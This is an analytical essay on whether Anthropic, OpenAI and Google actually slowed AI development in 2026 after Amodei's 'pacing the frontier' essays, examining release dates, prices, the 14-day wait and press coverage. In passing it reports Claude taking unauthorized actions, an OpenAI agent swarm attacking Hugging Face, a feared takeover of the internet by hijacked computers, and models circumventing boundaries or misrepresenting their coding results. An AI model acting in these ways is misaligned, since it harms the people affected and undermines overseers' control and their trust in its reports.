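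Anthropic no longer claims to stay behind the frontier. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that setting a good example works better when a company is in the lead, but concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic now promises to advance slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

### What "pacing" means

Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, noticed in August that OpenAI was using "pacing" to describe a pause in the development of some models, and that employees of leading laboratories were calling for "pacing the frontier". Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) called "pacing" a "more anodyne term". Axios reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases and pausing some training, but that "neither is stopping".

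In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argues that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. His reasons are that AI is increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was just as badly aligned could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

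But he adds that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have. He proposes embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) calls that commitment a serious step that no other laboratory had taken, but points out that although it lets other people check what Anthropic does, it does not slow anything down.

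Under Amodei's definition, releasing a model does not by itself break a company's promise. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, had taken a similar view in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports her argument that pacing means taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, rather than waiting for a fixed period. A company that finished its safety work quickly could therefore release models as often as before.

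Steven Adler, the former OpenAI safety researcher who had criticised the lack of a GPT-4.1 report, told Fortune (2026) that the temporary pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow but suggested another form of restraint, in which companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. The best model on sale would then improve more slowly, while the best model inside each company would improve as fast as before. A company could call that pacing, but it would do little about Amodei's worry that AI is speeding up AI research, because that research happens inside the companies.

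### The releases of 22 September

Ten days after Amodei's essay, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna within hours. Anthropic presented Opus 5.5 as close to its flagship at a much lower price. OpenAI's new models were cheaper, faster versions of its flagship, Astra, but according to an AFP story in The Straits Times, OpenAI claimed that they handled tasks substantially better than Anthropic's top models. If the claim was right, models that were modest by OpenAI's standards were better than anything its main rival sold.

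Journalists framed the launches in different ways. AFP described a tension between the companies' warnings and their products, under a headline about cheaper AI arriving "even as safety fears grow". Engadget wrote that the talk of slowing down "apparently won't stop" either company from releasing models. It called the new models "more powerful (and cheaper)" in its headline, but said in its opening paragraph that they offered similar performance to the flagships at lower cost. Both descriptions are defensible, because the models improved on their direct predecessors without clearly beating the flagships. Someone reading only the headline would probably conclude that the frontier had moved.

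Mint came closest to using the "not frontier" label. It reported that both companies had positioned the models as cost-efficient tools for everyday business tasks "rather than frontier research", which is Mint's summary, not a quotation from either company. Mint began by noting that the launches came days after both companies had urged slower development, so its readers saw both the apparent contradiction and the companies' answer to it.

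Price is the main thing that changes in a release of this kind, and the reports differ on it. Mint says Opus 5.5 was about 40% cheaper than its predecessor. But Engadget lists it at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Opus 5, which is a 20% cut. AFP also gives a figure of 20%, but in comparison with Fable. By list price, Opus 5.5 was 60% cheaper than Fable 5.1, which cost $10 and $50 according to TecAdmin. AFP's figure could refer to the cost of a finished task, but it matches the cut from Opus 5, which suggests that AFP mixed up the two models.

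The difference matters because customers can buy far more extra work with a 60% discount than with a 20% one. If Opus 5.5 matched Fable on most tasks, they could afford two and a half times as much work of near-flagship quality, even though the highest available capability had barely changed.

Whether the launches contradicted Amodei's call for a slowdown depends on whether a reader applies his sentence about taking enough time over safety or the one about improving capabilities more slowly. Anthropic had a reasonable case on safety, because Opus 5.5 came with Fable's safeguards and, according to Anthropic's claim reported by Engadget, tried to circumvent boundaries about 85% less often than past models. The launches show little about whether the companies were slowing capability improvements, because they must have done most of the training before the essay appeared.

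### The November flagships

The companies released new flagships in November, so they could no longer answer critics by pointing out that the models were just cheaper versions. TecAdmin reports that between 9 and 18 November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Google released three Gemini 4 models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Two months earlier, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had publicly supported Amodei's essay.

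The companies claimed real gains, citing their own figures. Anthropic reported that Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on FrontierSWE v2, a software engineering benchmark, compared with 62.3% for Opus 5.5. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, while using 22% fewer output tokens and costing 20% less per token.

Release dates show no slowdown either. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 came out 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came out 69 days later. Two intervals are too few to establish a trend, and they don't show how large each improvement was. But Amodei's essay was not followed by fewer flagship releases that autumn.

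OpenAI sells GPT-6.2 Sol as the efficient everyday model, at a quarter of Astra's price per token. It says Sol comes within half a point of Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, a coding benchmark, at about a fifth of the cost. Yet OpenAI rates both models Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. The company could truthfully say that Sol does not advance the frontier beyond Astra, but a slowdown that exempted Sol for this reason would exempt a model with the same Critical rating as Astra.

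### Amodei's second essay

In his second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he proposed legislation including limits on self-improvement and on the overall pace. He also described several steps Anthropic had already taken that affect different stages of a model's lifecycle.

Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that detect misuse, which delayed some launches. Johnson quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. It had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would extend the delay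 if it was not satisfied with its safety progress. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay.

He announced another experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the capability frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research on making future models more capable.

| Measure | What it slows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pause in general release | Customers' access to new frontier models | Models already on sale, and any release Anthropic does not class as a new frontier model |
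| Limits on internal use | Staff's work with one frontier model | Staff's work with other models |
| Later pretraining | The next base model, by at least six weeks | Smaller-scale internal research, and presumably further post-training of existing models |
| 14-day wait | A new model's contribution to capabilities research | Models that do not advance the frontier, and safety research |

Only the pretraining delay directly postpones the next generation of models. The pause in general release widens the gap between what Anthropic has and what the public can use, which is close to what Musk suggested. The pause can still prevent misuse by customers, which is Amodei's stated purpose for it.

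#### How news reports merged the measures

Johnson quotes the passages on general release and internal use accurately, but treats the release pause and the training delay as one. His article opens by saying that Anthropic is pausing the release of its latest model, then says that the delay gives researchers six more weeks to strengthen that model's safeguards. The six weeks apply to a model that Anthropic has not begun to pretrain. A reader could expect a finished model to go on sale in January, but Amodei gave no end date for the release pause.

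The Associated Press made the opposite simplification. Its story, which the television station WPXI published under the headline *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, covers the training delay but not the pause in releases. Readers of the story would not learn that customers were already waiting for models Anthropic had held back.

CNN's story on Scripps News and Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* both distinguished between the two. Amodei himself may have contributed to the confusion. He announced his essay in a post, reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), that gave the training delay as the only example of what Anthropic had done.

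#### Fable 5.2 and the pause

Anthropic opened Fable 5.2 to all customers on 9 November. Three weeks later, Amodei said the company had "recently" paused the general release of new frontier models. He did not say when the pause began, so at least three explanations could reconcile his statement with the release. Anthropic may have started the pause after 9 November. It may have started earlier but treated Fable 5.2 as an update to an existing model. Or it may have applied the pause only to models stronger than Fable 5.2.

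The last explanation is favoured by Amodei's reference to what "more capable models require" and by what Anthropic and OpenAI employees told Axios in November, that their companies' next models surpassed every released system. Whichever explanation is correct, Fable 5.2 remained on sale and the pause affected only future models.

If the pause began before 9 November, the label mattered a great deal. Anthropic described Fable 5.2 as its most capable model for technical work, and few customers would have guessed that a pause on "new frontier models" did not cover it. Anthropic could clarify this by publishing when the pause began and how it decides which models the pause covers.

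#### How much six weeks matters

Amodei called six weeks "substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the commercial risk to Anthropic, but the effect on the speed of progress is smaller. METR estimated that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace over the past year. If Anthropic made no progress for six weeks of the year and kept up the doubled pace for the other 46, it would still achieve what used to take 92 weeks, or 77% more than in a full year at the old pace. The delay also does not stop all progress, because smaller-scale research continues.

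How Anthropic uses the delay may matter more than its length. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring and was moving more than 100 others. It was also building restricted computing clusters to protect its model weights and checking whether important new training methods were safe before adopting them. These measures count as pacing by Toner's standard, even if the release schedule hardly changes.

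Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay appeared. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious setback, though share prices can move for many reasons.

### When "advances the frontier" triggers a wait

Under the 14-day rule, Anthropic's staff can use a new model in capabilities research immediately if the company judges that it does not advance the frontier. Otherwise, they have to wait.

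This is sensible in simple cases. If Anthropic's researchers already work with a stronger model, giving them a weaker one will probably not speed them up much. The comparison should include internal models because the rule is meant to slow a process inside the company.

The rule works less well for models that are cheap to run. A model that only equals the best existing one would be exempt from the wait. But if it were cheap enough, Anthropic could run many more copies at once, which might accelerate research more than a slightly more capable model would. A model that is weaker overall but unusually good at AI research could also be exempt. Anthropic could fix both problems by basing the rule on how much a model would speed up its research, instead of whether it advances the frontier.

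Amodei wants legislation to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as Anthropic's experiment. According to Mathur, the wait would apply to frontier models with significantly greater capabilities. The longer the wait, the more a company gains from judging that a model falls just short of "significantly greater", so legislators would need to specify who decides whether a model qualifies, and how.

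### Whether terminology changes people's judgement

Experiments on other terms suggest that a technology's name can affect how people judge it. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) varied the term they used for systems that make or support decisions about people. The terms included "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". In the first study, 397 people judged the properties these terms suggested. In the second, 622 people evaluated systems in particular uses. The term affected how complex people thought a system was and how much they trusted it.

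These results make it plausible that "not frontier" influences readers, but they don't show how, or by how much. "AI" and "algorithm" describe what kind of thing a system is, whereas "not frontier" compares it with other models. The participants were also members of the public, while many system card readers are journalists, regulators or competitors, who may be harder to sway.

No published experiment appears to have tested the "not frontier" label. Researchers could easily do so by showing all participants the same announcement and benchmark results, adding the sentence "this model does not advance the capability frontier" for half of them, and asking everyone whether the model needs outside testing and whether AI progress is slowing. If about half of people would call for testing without the label, the researchers would need roughly 1,570 participants in each group to have an 80% chance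 of detecting a 5-percentage-point difference.

Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh objects to the term "frontier AI". In *The harms of terminology* (2024), she argues that it draws attention to hypothetical catastrophes and away from harms that large models already cause. She also sees the term as a rebranding of those models, and thinks the word "frontier" carries colonial assumptions about who explores and who bears the consequences.

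Helfrich analyses language and does not measure its effect on readers. But if she is right about where the term directs attention, calling a model "not frontier" could do further damage by suggesting that the model needs little scrutiny of any kind. The sycophantic GPT-4o update harmed people in ordinary conversations, and that harm did not depend on whether the model was at the frontier.

The press coverage of 22 September gives some reason to doubt that companies can control the debate through wording. Mint repeated the companies' modest descriptions of their models, but all three outlets pointed out that new models had arrived soon after calls for a slowdown.

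### Cover for steady deployment, or a useful distinction

Some critics think talk of the frontier hides how little has changed. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Says It Hit the Brakes on AI Testing Following Autonomous Hacks* (2026) accused the leading companies of "paying lip service" to a slowdown while they kept training and deploying models. This criticism can hold even if the label is accurate, because a company could release a cheaper model every month, truthfully say each time that it does not advance the frontier, and still put much more AI into use by the end of the year.

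Changes in the market could strengthen that criticism. Siegler reported in August that the heads of Microsoft and Amazon were comfortable letting others lead at the frontier, and he wondered whether a capable enough model at a reasonable price would come to matter more than the best one. He also noted that this is easy for companies to say when they are behind, and that both are large investors in Anthropic and OpenAI. But if most customers choose cheaper models, a promise about the frontier will cover a shrinking share of the AI that people use.

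Some readers also suspect the motives behind Amodei's first essay. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes reactions that range from calling it marketing before Anthropic's stock-market listing to saying its proposal falls far short of what is needed. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports much of the proposed legislation but argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also pushes its rivals to race towards more powerful AI. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it, which would show whether Amodei objects to any pause or only to pausing alone.

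The best argument for keeping the distinction is that the most capable models may create dangers that cheaper ones do not. If the main concern is AI that speeds up its own development, delaying the strongest internal model by a month should help more than delaying a cheaper version of the previous flagship. A rule covering every release would also delay improvements in behaviour. For example, OpenAI reported that its cheaper GPT-6 models misrepresented the results of their coding work less often.

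This argument justifies slowing some models more than others, but not describing the industry as slowing down because its latest releases were cheap. It also requires companies to check that the cheaper model lacks the danger in question. They cannot assume that it does, since OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Sol a Critical rating. A sensible slowdown aimed at cyberattacks would cover Sol as well as Astra. One aimed at self-improvement should start with whatever model the company's own researchers find most useful, whether or not it is for sale.

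### Following the pace without the label

Readers can follow the pace of AI without accepting anyone's definition of "frontier". The simplest record is a list of each model's release date, price and availability. Such a list would have shown that the September launches mostly made existing abilities cheaper and that the November ones included new flagships. Counting launches alone would be misleading, because a company can split one improvement across several releases.

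A better measure of progress is the best score any general-access model has achieved on a fixed test, under stated settings. If this score keeps rising at the old rate after companies promise to slow down, the public frontier has not slowed, whatever they call their models. The best score available below a certain price would show whether capability is getting cheaper, which the overall record does not show. For example, TecAdmin relays Google's report that Gemini 4 Neon scored 61 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, third overall, at $3 per million input tokens. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra each cost $8.

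Neither score measures what companies are keeping to themselves. To judge that, readers need to know how long a company's staff have a new ability before its customers get it. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and on 9 June the company released Fable 5, a stronger model for general use. The gap was 15 weeks, except in the fields where Fable 5's safeguards limited it. If the gap grew to 30 weeks, the public would see slower progress even if Anthropic's research had not slowed.

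Companies rarely publish the dates needed to calculate this, and they publish scores for internal models even less often. Regular perplexity figures for new base models would help, and embedded evaluators could report the gap without revealing how the models work. But thezvi warns that companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Anthropic could start by publishing when it paused general releases, when it lifts the pause, when pretraining begins, and which new models it exempts from the 14-day wait, since none of these facts reveal trade secrets.
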